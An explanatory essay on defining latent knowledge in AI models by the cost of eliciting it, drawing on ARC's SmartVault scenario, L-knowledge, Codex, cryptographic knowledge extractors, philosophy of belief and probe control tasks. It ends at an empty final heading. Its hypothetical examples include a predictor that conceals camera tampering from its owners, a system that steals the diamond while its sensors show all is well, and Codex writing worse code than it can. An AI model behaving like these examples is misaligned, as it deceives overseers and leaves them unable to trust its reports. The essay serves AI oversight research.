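# Defining latent knowledge by the cost of eliciting it

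## What latent knowledge is, and why its cost might define it

In machine learning, latent knowledge is what a model has learned but does not state when asked in the ordinary way. A language model may answer a question wrongly even though its internal computation contains enough information to identify the right answer. A system that predicts video may compute that someone will tamper with the camera but still output a picture in which nothing looks wrong. Engineers want to recover this knowledge to make the same model more useful, and people who oversee AI systems want it so they can use it in their decisions. To tell whether a method has worked, both groups need an account of what it means for a model to know a fact. In one family of accounts, a model knows a fact if some procedure can get the model to report it with little enough effort.

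### Models and ways of questioning them

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, called weights. Training runs the network on examples, measures its error with a score called the loss, and repeatedly adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the loss. A trained model is the network with the weights it has when training stops. Those weights store what it has learned, but not as sentences that anyone could look up. The network uses the same weights for every input, and turns each input, layer by layer, into long lists of numbers called activations. The activations encode what the network has computed about that input so far, in a code that nobody designed.

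A language model takes in text, called the prompt, and outputs a probability for every possible next piece of text. Always choosing the most likely piece gives one fixed answer, while sampling picks pieces at random according to their probabilities, so repeated runs can give different answers. A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains to read a property from the model's activations, such as whether a statement in the prompt is true, without changing the model's weights. Fine-tuning changes the weights through further training, usually on a small set of new examples. Prompting, sampling, probing and fine-tuning are all elicitation procedures, which are ways to make a model report a fact or show an ability. The elicitation cost is what the procedure uses up in examples, bits, trained parameters, computation or search.

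### The SmartVault

The best-known statement of the problem is *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that does theoretical research on AI safety. It describes the SmartVault, an imaginary building designed to protect a diamond, whose sensors and actuators are controlled by an AI system. The system's core is a predictor, a model that takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and outputs the video the camera would show if the system took those actions. A search procedure runs many sequences through the predictor, a second model that imitates human ratings scores the predicted videos, and the system carries out a sequence whose video scores well.

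Many of the sequences are too complicated for a person to follow, so the human judges go by the video. Suppose one sequence ends with the diamond gone and the camera rigged to keep showing a diamond on a pedestal. An accurate predictor will output a video of a diamond on a pedestal, just as it would for a sequence that keeps the diamond safe. A better predictor would not help, because the output already correctly forecasts the camera's misleading picture.

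Yet the predictor seems to have had to compute the tampering to forecast the picture. Christiano and colleagues make this precise for a simplified predictor that reasons with a Bayes net, a network of variables linked by probabilities. If such a predictor expects to see a diamond because a robber will tamper with the camera, the tampering has to show up in the probabilities it infers for its other variables. They propose adding a reporter, a second output that shares the predictor's internal computation and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still on the pedestal. A reporter is hard to train because a human simulator, which answers as a person who saw the same video would, can fit the training data as well as a direct translator, which answers from the predictor's own model of the world. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) applies the hypothesis to language models, where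 internal features may track the truth while training fits the outputs to what an evaluator can observe.

The lack of a definition becomes a problem in real networks, which are messier than Bayes nets. A predictor might have learned only that a certain pattern of actions correlates with a calm picture. It would output the same video, but nothing inside it would represent the tampering. Christiano and colleagues say they have no formal definition of knowledge and rely on human judgement for now. Their informal criteria include whether some feature of the computation reliably tracks the fact, and whether this lowers the model's loss. Those are probably the right criteria, but they say they don't know how to test for them in an arbitrary case. A definition based on cost is attractive partly because one can run the procedure and measure its cost.

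### Two simple definitions and why they fail

The simplest proposal is that a model knows what it says. By this definition, the SmartVault predictor can't know about the tampering, because it outputs only video. Language models' answers change with the wording of the question and the method used to sample text, so it is unclear which answer should count.

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, measured how much a test of outputs can miss. They asked three open models roughly 1,700 questions about who is married to whom, who wrote a given book, which company made a product and which label released a record. They sampled 1,000 answers to each question and added the correct one by hand if it was missing. Then they trained a linear probe on other questions to score answers using the model's activations. For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every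 wrong one even though the model had not produced it in 1,000 tries. Averaged over the models, the probe found 40% more knowledge than measures based on output probabilities, but the gap was 57% for Google's Gemma and only 14% for Meta's Llama. *Split Personality Training* (2026) cites a related result by Mallen and Belrose (2024), whose probes recovered correct answers from the activations of "quirky" language models even when the outputs were wrong.

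A definition at the other extreme, that a model knows whatever anyone could infer from its internal state, includes the tampering again but also includes too much else. Suppose a predictor has represented the positions of a long row of dominoes and computed nothing further. The positions determine how the row will fall, so a reasoner with unlimited time could work out the fall from the predictor's state. By this definition the predictor already knows how the row will fall, even though the reasoner would do all the work. A reporter that met this standard would have to simulate everything that follows from the predictor's state, in as much detail as the question required. The extra information would not make the reporter less safe, but producing it would take too much computation to be feasible.

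Logicians call this difficulty logical omniscience. In the usual formal treatment of knowledge, an agent knows every tautology and every logical consequence of what it knows, which no real agent does. Joseph Halpern and Riccardo Pucella's *Dealing With Logical Omniscience* compares four ways of dealing with the problem. One of them, algorithmic knowledge, defines what an agent knows by a particular procedure instead of by logical consequence. Roughly, an agent knows a statement if its knowledge algorithm returns "Yes" when queried about it. This is already close to a definition by elicitation, except that it sets no limit on how long the algorithm may take.

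Scott Aaronson's *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) has an example that shows why a definition of latent knowledge should limit the work allowed to elicit it. The largest known prime at the time was $2^{43112609}-1$. Let $p'$ be the first prime larger than that. This description picks out exactly one number, which is certainly prime, and a simple program is guaranteed to find it eventually. Still, nobody would accept $p'$ as a new record. Aaronson suggests this is because mathematicians have an algorithm that writes out the digits of $2^k-1$ in a number of steps proportional to the number of digits, but had no similarly efficient algorithm that provably outputs the next prime. Both numbers follow from what mathematicians already know, but they differ in how much computation it takes to write them out with known algorithms.

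### The general form

A cost-based definition sets a limit somewhere between these extremes. Let $M$ be a model, $F$ a fact, $E$ a class of elicitation procedures and $B$ a threshold, the highest elicitation cost at which the model still counts as knowing the fact. Then:

> $M$ knows $F$, relative to $E$ and $B$, if some procedure in $E$ that costs at most $B$ makes $M$ report $F$.

Equivalently, let $C_E(M,F)$ be the lowest cost of any procedure in $E$ that makes $M$ report $F$. The model knows the fact when $C_E(M,F)\le B$. The simple definitions are limiting cases. If $E$ contains only the ordinary question and $B$ is just enough to ask it once, a model knows only the facts it reports when asked. If $E$ allows any computation on the internal state and $B$ is unlimited, the predictor knows how the dominoes will fall. Latent knowledge consists of the facts that the model doesn't report in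 answer to the ordinary question but that some procedure in $E$ can elicit at a cost of at most $B$.

One working procedure within budget $B$ is enough to show that $C_E(M,F)$ is at most $B$. Showing that it is higher requires ruling out every procedure in the class within that budget, and experimenters usually try only a few.

The form is a template, and it settles nothing until someone fills in the class of procedures, the unit of cost, the threshold and a control. (L-knowledge, for example, fills in the first three by limiting the length and running time of a program that reads the predictor's state.) The choice of class can reverse the verdict for the same weights. In the 9% of questions above, the model does not know the answer if $E$ is sampling with a budget of 1,000 draws, and does know it if $E$ includes a linear probe. Gekhman and colleagues accept this and define knowledge relative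 to a scoring method $S$. For a question $q$, let $\Omega$ be the set of all pairs of a correct answer $a$ and a plausible wrong answer $\tilde a$. The degree of knowledge is the share of pairs that the method ranks the right way round:

$$K_q = \frac{1}{|\Omega|}\sum_{(a,\tilde a)\in\Omega} \mathbb{1}\left[S(q,a) > S(q,\tilde a)\right]$$

Knowledge is perfect when this share is 1 for every phrasing of the question. "Report" is meant weakly here, because the probe only has to recognise the right answer in a list. If the answer isn't in the list, the probe can't help a user who wants the model to state it unaided.

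Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi (2026), in *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition*, tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, on the identifiers for terms in a medical vocabulary (ataxia is HP:0001251). They credited the model with latent knowledge of an identifier if at least one of 50 samples was correct. In the general form, the class is sampling, the unit is one sample and the threshold is 50. They then fine-tuned the model on 800 terms and recorded the epoch, or pass through the training data, in which it first got each identifier right. The model took an average of 2.9 epochs for identifiers it had latent knowledge of and 11.4 for the others.

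Samples and epochs are quite different units, but they largely agree about which facts were easy to elicit. This is some evidence that cost measures a property of the model and is not just an artefact of one method. However, the data do not suggest a natural place for the threshold. Among the terms with latent knowledge, those that came out right in at least a tenth of the samples took 1.0 epochs of fine-tuning and the rest took 3.4, so the difficulty seems to rise gradually. By the twentieth epoch, the model also gave the correct identifier for 69.7% of the terms for which 50 samples had produced no correct answer, so a correct answer after that much fine-tuning is little evidence of what the model knew beforehand.

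### Revealed or taught

A fact is revealed if it came from the model, and taught if the elicitation procedure supplied it. The general form alone does not separate the two. A prompt that contains the answer and asks the model to repeat it takes very little effort, and it makes almost any model report almost anything. The general form therefore needs a control, which applies the same procedure where the knowledge is known to be absent. If the procedure succeeds there too, its success with $M$ is not evidence that $M$ had the knowledge.

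For sampling, simple arithmetic gives a rough control. Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi used a vocabulary of 18,961 concepts, so a model that guessed evenly among their identifiers would hit the right one within 50 samples for about one term in 380. Real guesses cluster on familiar identifiers, so the true rate could be higher for common terms. Probes and fine-tuning need more care, because both learn from labelled examples. Gekhman and colleagues require a scoring method that has not been fitted on the fact it is testing.

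The distinction is much older than computing. In Plato's *Meno* (W. R. M. Lamb's 1924 translation), Socrates claims that what people call learning is really recollection. To prove it, he questions a slave boy who has never studied geometry, and he asks Meno, the boy's master, to watch whether he ever teaches the boy instead of questioning him. Socrates describes a square with sides of two feet, which has an area of four square feet, and asks for the side of a square with twice that area. The boy says four feet, and Socrates leads him to see that this gives sixteen square feet. The boy then tries three feet, which gives nine, and after that he admits that he does not know.

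Socrates then draws three more squares against the original to make a large one of sixteen square feet, and draws a diagonal across each of the four so that the diagonals enclose a tilted square in the middle. He asks the boy how large the tilted square is, and the boy says he does not understand, so Socrates breaks the question up. Each diagonal cuts its square in half, and the tilted square contains four of these halves while the original contains two. The tilted square is therefore twice the size of the original, or eight square feet, and its side is the original's diagonal. Meno agrees that every opinion was the boy's own and that he is, in Plato's words, "recovering the knowledge out of himself".

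The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Plato: Meno* grants that Socrates asks leading questions and even shows the answer in the form of a question, but it gives more weight to the boy's working out the reasoning from true beliefs he already had. Gregory Vlastos examined the lesson as data before he turned to the theory of recollection, and viewed that way, the lesson seems to have two parts. Socrates taught the boy which line to use by drawing the diagonal for him after the boy had tried two lengths and run out of ideas. The boy then found that the square on this line measures eight square feet by counting halves, and he was not merely nodding along, since he balked once. This second part was revealed, or at least derived from what he already had. The case would have been stronger if, as a control, Socrates had drawn a wrong line, asked equally leading questions about it, and seen whether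 the boy assented.

The University of Cambridge's *ChatGPT seemed to think on the fly* describes an experiment in which Nadav Marco and Andreas Stylianides put the same problem to ChatGPT-4, an older OpenAI model. The chatbot answered with algebra, and kept to it when they objected that its answer was only approximate. It produced the diagonal after they wrote that they were disappointed not to get an "elegant and exact" answer. Unlike Socrates, they had not drawn the diagonal, and their complaint hinted at most that a neater solution existed, so a few prompts had revealed the solution rather than supplied it.

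They could not tell whether the chatbot had recalled Plato's solution, which it described in full when they asked about the dialogue, or had worked out the geometry afresh. The answer came from the model in either case, but deriving a result takes computation that recalling it does not, so the difference affects the cost of eliciting it. They also asked for a rectangle of twice the area and the same proportions, and the chatbot wrongly answered that no geometrical solution was available. When they asked about a triangle, it again began with algebra, but gave a correct geometrical answer after slightly more prompting. Had they stopped at its first reply about the triangle, they would have wrongly concluded that it lacked this knowledge.

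## Definitions that state a cost limit

Researchers have filled in this general form for different purposes. OpenAI needed to define what it means for a code-writing model to be able to do better than it did. Abram Demski, an AI safety theorist, wanted to define the SmartVault predictor's knowledge without requiring a reporter to work out everything. Decades earlier, cryptographers had to define what it means for one computer to convince another that it knows a secret.

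### Capability after a little fine-tuning

Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, introduced Codex, an OpenAI model that writes Python programs. They expected the model to continue text in kind, so that after buggy code it would write more buggy code even if it could write correct code. Testing this required a definition of "could". They call a model capable of a task X if it has the capacity, possibly latent, to perform X, and they give two sufficient conditions:

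- Someone can make the model perform X by prompting, by fine-tuning on much less data than pre-training used, by operating on the model's internals, or by another technique that "harnesses capabilities latent in the model rather than adding new capabilities".
- The model is capable of some other task Y, and researchers know that it has to do X in order to solve Y.

In the general form, the class of procedures includes almost anything, the unit is the amount of fine-tuning data, and the threshold is some small fraction of the data used in pre-training, the first and largest stage of training.

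"Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code" defines a model as misaligned if it outputs B where the user would prefer A, even though it can output A and can tell when the user wants A and when B. The paper tested Codex on 158 programming problems, placing three other problems with solutions before each one. When those solutions contained subtle bugs, such as off-by-one errors, Codex wrote worse code than when they were correct, and the gap grew with the size of the model. Instructing Codex to write correct code regardless helped only a little. The better results after correct examples are good evidence that Codex was capable of better code, because the examples never included the problem at hand and so could not have supplied its solution.

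The other half of the argument is weaker. Chen and colleagues assumed that Codex could easily be fine-tuned to detect the instruction, and concluded, without testing this, that it could tell when a user wanted correct code. But the fine-tuning might teach the model a distinction it had never made. The clause about not adding new capabilities would rule this out, but applying it requires knowing whether the ability was latent, which the definition is supposed to determine. On another reading, the clause restricts only the unnamed other techniques. The definition is then no longer circular, but a model counts as capable of giving an answer even if the prompt has to contain that answer.

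The training of Codex suggests a way out of the circle. Models trained on general text solved almost none of the problems in the team's test set. After fine-tuning on 100 billion tokens (short pieces of text) of code, the largest model solved 28.8% of them with one attempt each. But the team found that starting with a pre-trained language model made learning faster without improving the results. The code was enough to teach the ability, so success after that much fine-tuning is no evidence that the original model had a latent ability to program. Comparing training with and without the pre-trained model is a control in the sense of the general form, and it requires no prior judgement about what was latent.

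Chen and colleagues also leave open how reliably a capable model must perform the task. They show three problems that the largest Codex model solves in a single attempt with probability 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. For the hardest, a hundred attempts would include a correct one about 39% of the time. Codex-S, a further fine-tuned version, solved 37.7% of the test problems with one attempt, and 77.5% when the team used automatic tests to pick out a correct program from 100 attempts. It solved 44.5% when they instead picked the program to which the model gave the highest average probability. Much of the gain therefore depended on the tests, which contain information about the right answer that the model did not provide.

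The condition about a second task Y lets us credit a model with X without eliciting X. One such argument is that the SmartVault predictor must know about the tampering because it predicts the picture. The weak point is the premise that Y requires X, which is false for a predictor that has learned only a correlation between actions and pictures.

Both conditions concern tasks, and the data limit works poorly for facts. Teaching a model to program takes a great many examples, so a model that programs well after a few hundred probably had most of the skill already. But a few repetitions of one example may be enough to teach a fact, and a limit set relative to pre-training allows far more than that. The conditions are also sufficient but not necessary, so a model that fails under every technique anyone has tried might still be capable of the task.

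### L-knowledge

Demski began with the broadest definition, on which the predictor knows whatever anyone could infer from its state, and looked for ways to narrow it. The result is three levels of knowledge, numbered by how hard they would make the reporter's job. Level 3 is this broadest definition. At level 2, a predictor knows something if a computationally close version of the predictor could report it. This excludes, for example, the contents of a book that the predictor holds only in encrypted form. Level 1 also requires the predictor to know that it knows. Demski gives the example of a person who believes that water consists of tiny demons, but whose predictions about water all agree with chemistry. A close version of this person would answer questions as a chemist does, so the person knows the chemistry at level 2 but not at level 1.

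L-knowledge is a provisional attempt to make level 2 exact. Let $X$ be a yes-or-no fact that varies from one situation to another, such as whether someone has tampered with the camera. A program of length $K$ reads the predictor's execution trace, a full record of its computation in a situation $s$, and runs for time $T$. It outputs two bits. The first, $d$, indicates whether the program can decide $X$ in this situation, and the second, $v$, gives the value of $X$ if it can. Whenever the program does decide, it has to be right:

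$$d(s)=1 \;\Rightarrow\; v(s)=X(s)\quad\text{for every } s$$

The predictor has L-knowledge of $X$ in a particular situation if some such program outputs $d=1$ there and

$$K+\log T<L$$

If $K$ is in bits and the logarithm is to base 2, adding one bit to the program increases the sum as much as doubling the running time. With $L=100$, a 60-bit program could run for just under $2^{40}$ steps, or about a trillion. The sum $K+\log_2 T$ is the logarithm of the number of steps it would take to run every $K$-bit string as a program for $T$ steps, because there are $2^K$ such strings and running them all would take $2^K\cdot T$ steps.

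The first output bit lets the program decline to answer. If the program had to answer in every situation, a predictor would count as knowing about tampering only if a reporter could always tell correctly whether any had occurred. A predictor that understands cameras but not microphones would then count as knowing nothing about tampering with either. If the program instead had to be right only in the one situation under discussion, every predictor would count as knowing the answer to every yes-or-no question, because one very short program always outputs "yes", another always outputs "no", and one of them must be right.

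A similar trick works even with the opt-out bit. A program can recognise a single situation, output a stored answer there and opt out everywhere else. It is never wrong, and it only has to be long enough to pick out that situation. If there are a million possible situations, a 30-bit fingerprint of the trace would almost certainly distinguish one from all the others, so a program that checks the fingerprint and outputs a stored bit needs little more than 30 bits and some fixed code. A program that translates a large network's internal state into an answer about tampering would probably be far longer. Any $L$ high enough to allow the translator would then also allow these short programs, and the predictor would count as knowing every fact about every situation.

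In the terms of the general form, a program with the right answer stored in it teaches the fact. A program of the same length would work equally well on the trace of an untrained network, which has learned nothing. The definition allows such programs because it requires only that a suitable program exist, whether or not anyone could write it. Demski recognised this loophole and accepted it, because extra true information does not make a reporter less safe. But this defence works only if real knowledge always implies L-knowledge, which Demski doubted.

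One reason for doubt is that L-knowledge requires the program to be right every time it answers. A translation that is right 95% of the time does not qualify, even if it is short and fast. Probes on real networks make errors, so the definition, taken literally, would disqualify nearly all of them unless they could give no answer in the cases they would get wrong. Demski mentions a relaxed version that requires only a stated percentage of correct answers, but does not develop it. That version would also need a baseline, because if tampering occurs in 5% of cases, a program that always answers "no tampering" is right 95% of the time.

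A commenter raised a different objection, that a fixed $L$ allows only finitely many knowable variables. There are fewer than $2^L$ programs shorter than $L$ bits, and each can fully decide at most one variable. This limit is hardly restrictive, since it is already around $10^{90}$ at $L=300$. The commenter's more serious worry is that, for programs of realistic size, there may be no value of $L$ high enough to be useful and low enough to exclude anything. Raising $L$ makes room for more variables, but above some point the answer to whether a variable is known is trivially yes. The fingerprint example also suggests this problem.

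Two versions of the SmartVault failure show why Demski is also concerned with planning. In the first, a burglar takes the diamond using an undetectable sensor exploit, and the system understands what is happening but does nothing because its reward doesn't change. Calling this negligence implies that the system could have taken the theft into account. Under L-knowledge, "could" means that some version of the system, not too long or too slow, does take it into account. In the second, the system itself launches the vault's contents into space, including the diamond, while the sensors go on showing that all is well. Here the system uses what it knows against its owners, who need assurance that a reporter can tell them anything the system can use in this way.

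A system has planning-knowledge of $X$ if its plans importantly rely on $X$, so that it would act differently to reach similar ends in a world where $X$ was different. Demski conjectures, without proof, that planning-knowledge of $X$ implies L-knowledge of $X$ for some fairly low $L$. This is plausible because a plan that varies with $X$ carries information about $X$. But the plan may also depend on many other variables, and a program that recovers $X$ from the trace might have to separate it from all of them.

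L-knowledge also limits only the computation needed to run the right program, and finding that program could still be intractable. Even at 200 bits there are too many programs to try them all, and someone who tried would need a way to recognise the correct one. Demski hoped that level 1, where the predictor knows what it knows, might make the translation easier to find, but had no idea how to formalise it.

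### The knowledge extractor

Cryptographers define knowledge without referring to a stored answer. In a proof of knowledge, a prover exchanges messages with a verifier to convince it that the prover knows a secret. *On Defining Proofs of Knowledge* (Bellare and Goldreich, 1992) builds on Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff's idea that a machine knows a secret if one could modify it to output the secret. The paper represents the possible modifications as algorithms that use the machine as a component. One such algorithm, the knowledge extractor, sends the prover messages, reads its replies and must output the secret within a bounded time.

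Their example uses two graphs, $G_1$ and $G_2$, that are the same network of points and lines with the points labelled differently. The secret is the relabelling that turns one into the other. The prover scrambles the labels of $G_1$ at random and sends the result, $H$, to the verifier. The verifier then picks $G_1$ or $G_2$ at random and asks how to relabel it to get $H$. A prover who knows the secret can always answer, but one who doesn't can still guess which graph the verifier will pick, make $H$ from that graph, and pass half the time.

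Unlike the verifier, the extractor can rewind the prover. After receiving $H$, it requests the relabelling from $G_1$ to $H$, then returns the prover to the moment just after it sent $H$ and requests the relabelling from $G_2$ to $H$. If both answers are correct, applying the first relabelling and then the inverse of the second gives the secret. If the prover convinces the verifier with probability $p$, both answers are correct with probability at least $2p-1$, so the extractor needs at most $1/(2p-1)$ attempts on average. This bound is two attempts for a prover that passes 75% of the time and fifty for one that passes 51% of the time.

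The general definition has the same shape. Let $x$ be the public input (here the two graphs), $|x|$ its length, and $p(x)$ the probability that the prover convinces the verifier. A single extractor has to work for every prover with $p(x)>\kappa(x)$, and its expected number of steps must be at most

$$\frac{|x|^c}{p(x)-\kappa(x)}$$

for some constant $c$. The term $\kappa(x)$ is the knowledge error, roughly the probability that the verifier accepts although the prover does not know the secret. It is one half for a single round of the graph protocol. As $p(x)$ falls towards $\kappa(x)$ the time allowed grows without limit, and at or below $\kappa(x)$ the definition requires nothing, because passing that often is no evidence of knowledge. Repeating the protocol reduces the error. Bellare and Goldreich proved that $m$ rounds in sequence bring it down to essentially $\kappa^m$, so twenty rounds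 of the graph protocol leave an error of about one in a million.

The knowledge error serves as a control, since a prover's success counts only if it exceeds that error. Earlier definitions set a fixed threshold, requiring an efficient extractor only for provers whose chance of success stayed above some fixed power of $1/|x|$ as the inputs grew. Some provers fall below every such threshold on some inputs but still succeed too often to ignore. This mattered when a protocol had Alice send Bob a secret only if he had shown that he already knew it, because under those definitions nobody could prove that she told him nothing new. Bellare and Goldreich's bound covers these provers by giving the extractor more time as their chance of success falls.

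They also give an equivalent version that resembles Demski's opt-out bit. The extractor runs in expected polynomial time, so its average number of steps is at most a fixed power of the input's length, and it may output a failure symbol. It must output the secret with probability at least $p(x)-\kappa(x)$. Repeating this extractor until it succeeds gives one of the original kind, at least when the knowledge error is zero. A fast procedure that sometimes works is thus as good as a slower one that always does, provided that it never outputs a wrong answer.

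Both versions limit an average, so an extractor may occasionally run for a very long time. Goldreich's *Strong Proofs of Knowledge* proposes a stricter notion in which the machines always stop within polynomial time. Bellare and Goldreich's *On Probabilistic versus Deterministic Provers in the Definition of Proofs Of Knowledge* shows that it matters whether the definition covers randomized provers or only deterministic ones, though it bridges the gap in all natural cases. A limit on the resources used to elicit facts from a language model raises the same issues. A limit of 50 samples on average allows some runs to use many more, and a model that always gives its most likely answer behaves differently from one that draws answers at random.

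The extractor gets the public input and the prover's messages, but not the prover's private inputs or random choices. Bellare and Goldreich defend this by arguing that a proof of knowledge concerns what the prover demonstrates by interacting, which may be less than everything it knows. In machine-learning terms, the extractor may prompt, sample and rewind the conversation, but it may not use a probe. Each message from the prover also counts as one step, however much computation went into it. This lets Bellare and Goldreich define knowledge for machines with no time limit, which may know things that nobody else could work out in feasible time. L-knowledge likewise counts the computation needed to read the trace, but not the computation that produced it.

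The same extractor has to work for all provers and all inputs, so it cannot have the secret stored in it. But if the secret is easy enough to compute, the extractor could compute it by itself, and then every prover that passed would count as knowing it. Cryptographers avoid this by choosing secrets that are hard to find. In Bellare and Goldreich's login scheme, for example, the secret is a square root modulo a product of two large primes, and the scheme relies on such roots being hard for anyone else to compute. Facts about the world are not guaranteed to be hard to compute. An extractor could not calculate an arbitrary label, such as a medical term's identifier, but it could calculate the fall of the dominoes. In the cryptographic schemes, the extractor can also check a candidate secret, for example by applying the relabelling to $G_1$ and comparing the result with $G_2$. The owners of the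 SmartVault have no such check for a report of tampering, which is why they wanted a reporter.

### Knowledge as use

ARC's informal criterion has no cost limit. In reply to Demski, Paul Christiano restated it roughly as saying that a model knows the value of $X$ when it behaves differently depending on $X$ in order to get a lower loss. Christiano thought that this credits a model with strictly less knowledge than Demski's level 2 does, because the model has to be using the knowledge. The criterion neither implies level 1 nor follows from it, since a model's behaviour can depend on an estimate of $X$ without the model knowing that it does.

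The two approaches differ on facts that are easy to derive but play no part in the prediction. Suppose the predictor tracks how many people are in each corner of the vault but never adds the numbers up. A very short program could read the trace and report the total, so the predictor has L-knowledge of it. But if nothing in the prediction depends on the total, the predictor does not know it by the use criterion. The approaches also differ in the opposite case, where a fact shapes the model's behaviour but is hard to extract from the trace. Demski's conjecture is, in effect, that this does not happen when a system plans.

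The use criterion handles stored answers better than L-knowledge does. The existence of a program that contains the answer doesn't affect the predictor's loss, so it is irrelevant to what the predictor knows. But it is hard to say what "depending on $X$" means. Christiano and colleagues list several signs of knowledge, one of which is that the model's output on the input in question gets a much lower loss in the real world than it would in a counterfactual where a different answer was right. The result depends on which counterfactual is chosen, and they specify only "some kind of counterfactual". For example, suppose the plan is one in which the thief removes the diamond and rigs the camera to show it still in place. If the counterfactual is a world in which the diamond is safe and nobody touches the camera, the screen still shows a diamond, so the predicted video does equally well and the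 predictor seems not to know about the theft. If the counterfactual is a world in which the thief takes the diamond but the rigging fails, the screen shows an empty pedestal, so the prediction would be badly wrong and the predictor seems to know about the rigging.

Christiano thinks the problem of eliciting latent knowledge is not well defined mainly because latent knowledge has no formal definition. He and Demski disagree mostly about how much this matters now. Christiano would work on cases where the model obviously knows the fact, because every proposed method already fails on some of them, and he expects progress there to clear up most of the borderline cases. A definition matters more for arguments that the problem is impossible to solve, since Christiano says these very often involve murky cases. Demski hoped that a good definition might lead fairly directly to a method. L-knowledge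 has not done that, but writing it down revealed the loophole and the planning conjecture, which no one could have stated as precisely using an informal criterion.

### Having a belief and being ready to form one

Philosophers have a related dispute about people. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006), Harry thinks that plaid ties are hideous, but he seldom has that thought in mind. The belief is occurrent when he does and dispositional the rest of the time. On a common view, Harry stores a representation of the belief in memory and retrieves it when he needs it. A fact that a language model states after a better prompt might be latent in this way.

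But people also seem to believe many things they have never stored. Anyone who believes there are eight planets also seems to believe there are fewer than nine, fewer than ten, and so on. Daniel Dennett's work suggests that a person implicitly believes whatever is swiftly derivable from their explicit beliefs. This is a cost limit measured in time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that swiftness is a matter of degree, so this limit, like other thresholds, draws no sharp line between what someone implicitly believes and what they could merely derive.

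Robert Audi objects in *Dispositional Beliefs and Dispositions to Believe* (1994) that being ready to form a belief when asked differs from already having it. Someone asked whether the word "Thursday" has more than seven letters will count and say yes within a few seconds. They already knew how to spell the word, but they probably had no belief about whether it had more than seven letters until they were asked. The slave boy in Plato's dialogue is a slower example, if he formed his belief about the tilted square only as Socrates questioned him.

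A low cost of elicitation does not show whether the model already had the answer or produced it on request. This objection applies most strongly to L-knowledge, which by design counts as knowledge whatever a close version of the predictor could report, and to the general form for the same reason. It mostly doesn't apply to the Codex definition when the definition is used for tasks, because someone can be capable of addition without having stored every sum, but it does apply when the task is to state a fact. A prover that works out the secret afresh for every conversation satisfies the extractor definition as well as one that keeps it in memory. That is harmless in a login scheme, which only has to keep out people who can't produce the secret. The objection mostly doesn't apply to the use criterion, because a belief that a model would form only if someone asked can't already be lowering its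 loss.

How much the distinction matters depends on what the definition is for. An engineer who wants correct answers from a model can ignore it, and so can an overseer who only wants to be told about tampering. But it matters to anyone who accuses a model of hiding something. Demski holds that a system deceives someone only if it knows it is doing so, which requires knowing that a close version of itself could tell the truth. A model that works out an answer only when asked has not been concealing it, even if eliciting it takes little effort.

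## Controls that show whether a probe found a fact or learned it

A probe learns from labelled examples, so part of its success may come from the labels and not from the model. Suppose a researcher wants to find out whether a language model distinguishes nouns from verbs. The researcher trains a probe to predict each word's part of speech from the model's activations on thousands of sentences, and the probe is right 97% of the time on new sentences. The model may have computed each word's part of speech. But perhaps the activations only identify the word, and the probe learned from its labels that "dog" is a noun. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) points out that when activations preserve the whole input, a flexible enough probe with enough labels can learn any task from them.

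How serious this problem is depends on what a probe can learn from its labels. Gekhman and colleagues tested their probe on questions it wasn't trained on, and knowing who one person married doesn't help with anyone else. Their probe might have learned a general cue, such as a preference for famous names, but not the individual answers. Grammar is riskier because the same words appear in the training and test sentences. Tampering in the SmartVault would also be risky, since a few rules might cover many situations and a probe could learn those rules itself.

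### A random label for every word

Hewitt and Liang's control task measures how much a probe can learn from labels alone. They worked with ELMo, an early language model that turns each word of a sentence into a list of numbers that depends on the surrounding words, and with an English corpus that uses 45 part-of-speech tags. The procedure has four steps:

1. For every distinct word in the vocabulary, draw one of the 45 tags at random, in proportion to how often each tag occurs in the real data.
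2. Relabel the corpus so that every occurrence of a word carries the tag drawn for it, whatever the sentence. If "dog" draws the tag for past-tense verbs, it counts as a past-tense verb everywhere.
3. Train a new probe of the same design on the same activations, using the random tags.
4. Test it on held-out sentences, and subtract its accuracy from that of the probe trained on the real tags.

The result is the probe's selectivity:

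$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on real labels} - \text{accuracy on control labels}$$

ELMo can't have learned the random tags, so a probe can predict them only by identifying each word and memorizing its tag. Each word must keep the same tag throughout, because if every occurrence had its own random tag, nothing learned in training would carry over to the test, and even the most flexible probe would score at chance.

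Hewitt and Liang compared linear probes, which only take weighted sums of the activations, with multilayer probes, which first compute a hidden layer of intermediate values. These are their accuracies on ELMo's first layer, in per cent:

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Linear, limited to rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
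| The same, with dropout | 97.5 | 93.4 | 4.1 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

Adding a hidden layer of 1,000 units to the linear probe raised accuracy by 0.1 points on the real tags and by 21.6 points on the random ones, so the extra flexibility almost entirely helped the probe memorise. Dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training, was the most popular way to restrain probes, but it did not help. Shrinking the hidden layer to 10 units helped and barely reduced accuracy on the real tags. Training on fewer sentences also helped, presumably because real grammar takes fewer examples to learn than a long list of arbitrary tags.

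Simple probes were not clearly better on a harder task, in which the probe had to identify the word that each word in a sentence depends on grammatically. In the control, each word was randomly assigned to always point to itself, to the first word or to the last word. A probe with one hidden layer scored 92.3% on the real task and 93.0% on the control, so its selectivity was negative. The simpler probe was more selective (6.6 points) but scored only 89.0% on the real task. Hewitt and Liang accept that the simplest probes may be unable to extract some information about sentence structure, and that a researcher may sometimes want a more flexible one.

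### The information-theoretic objection

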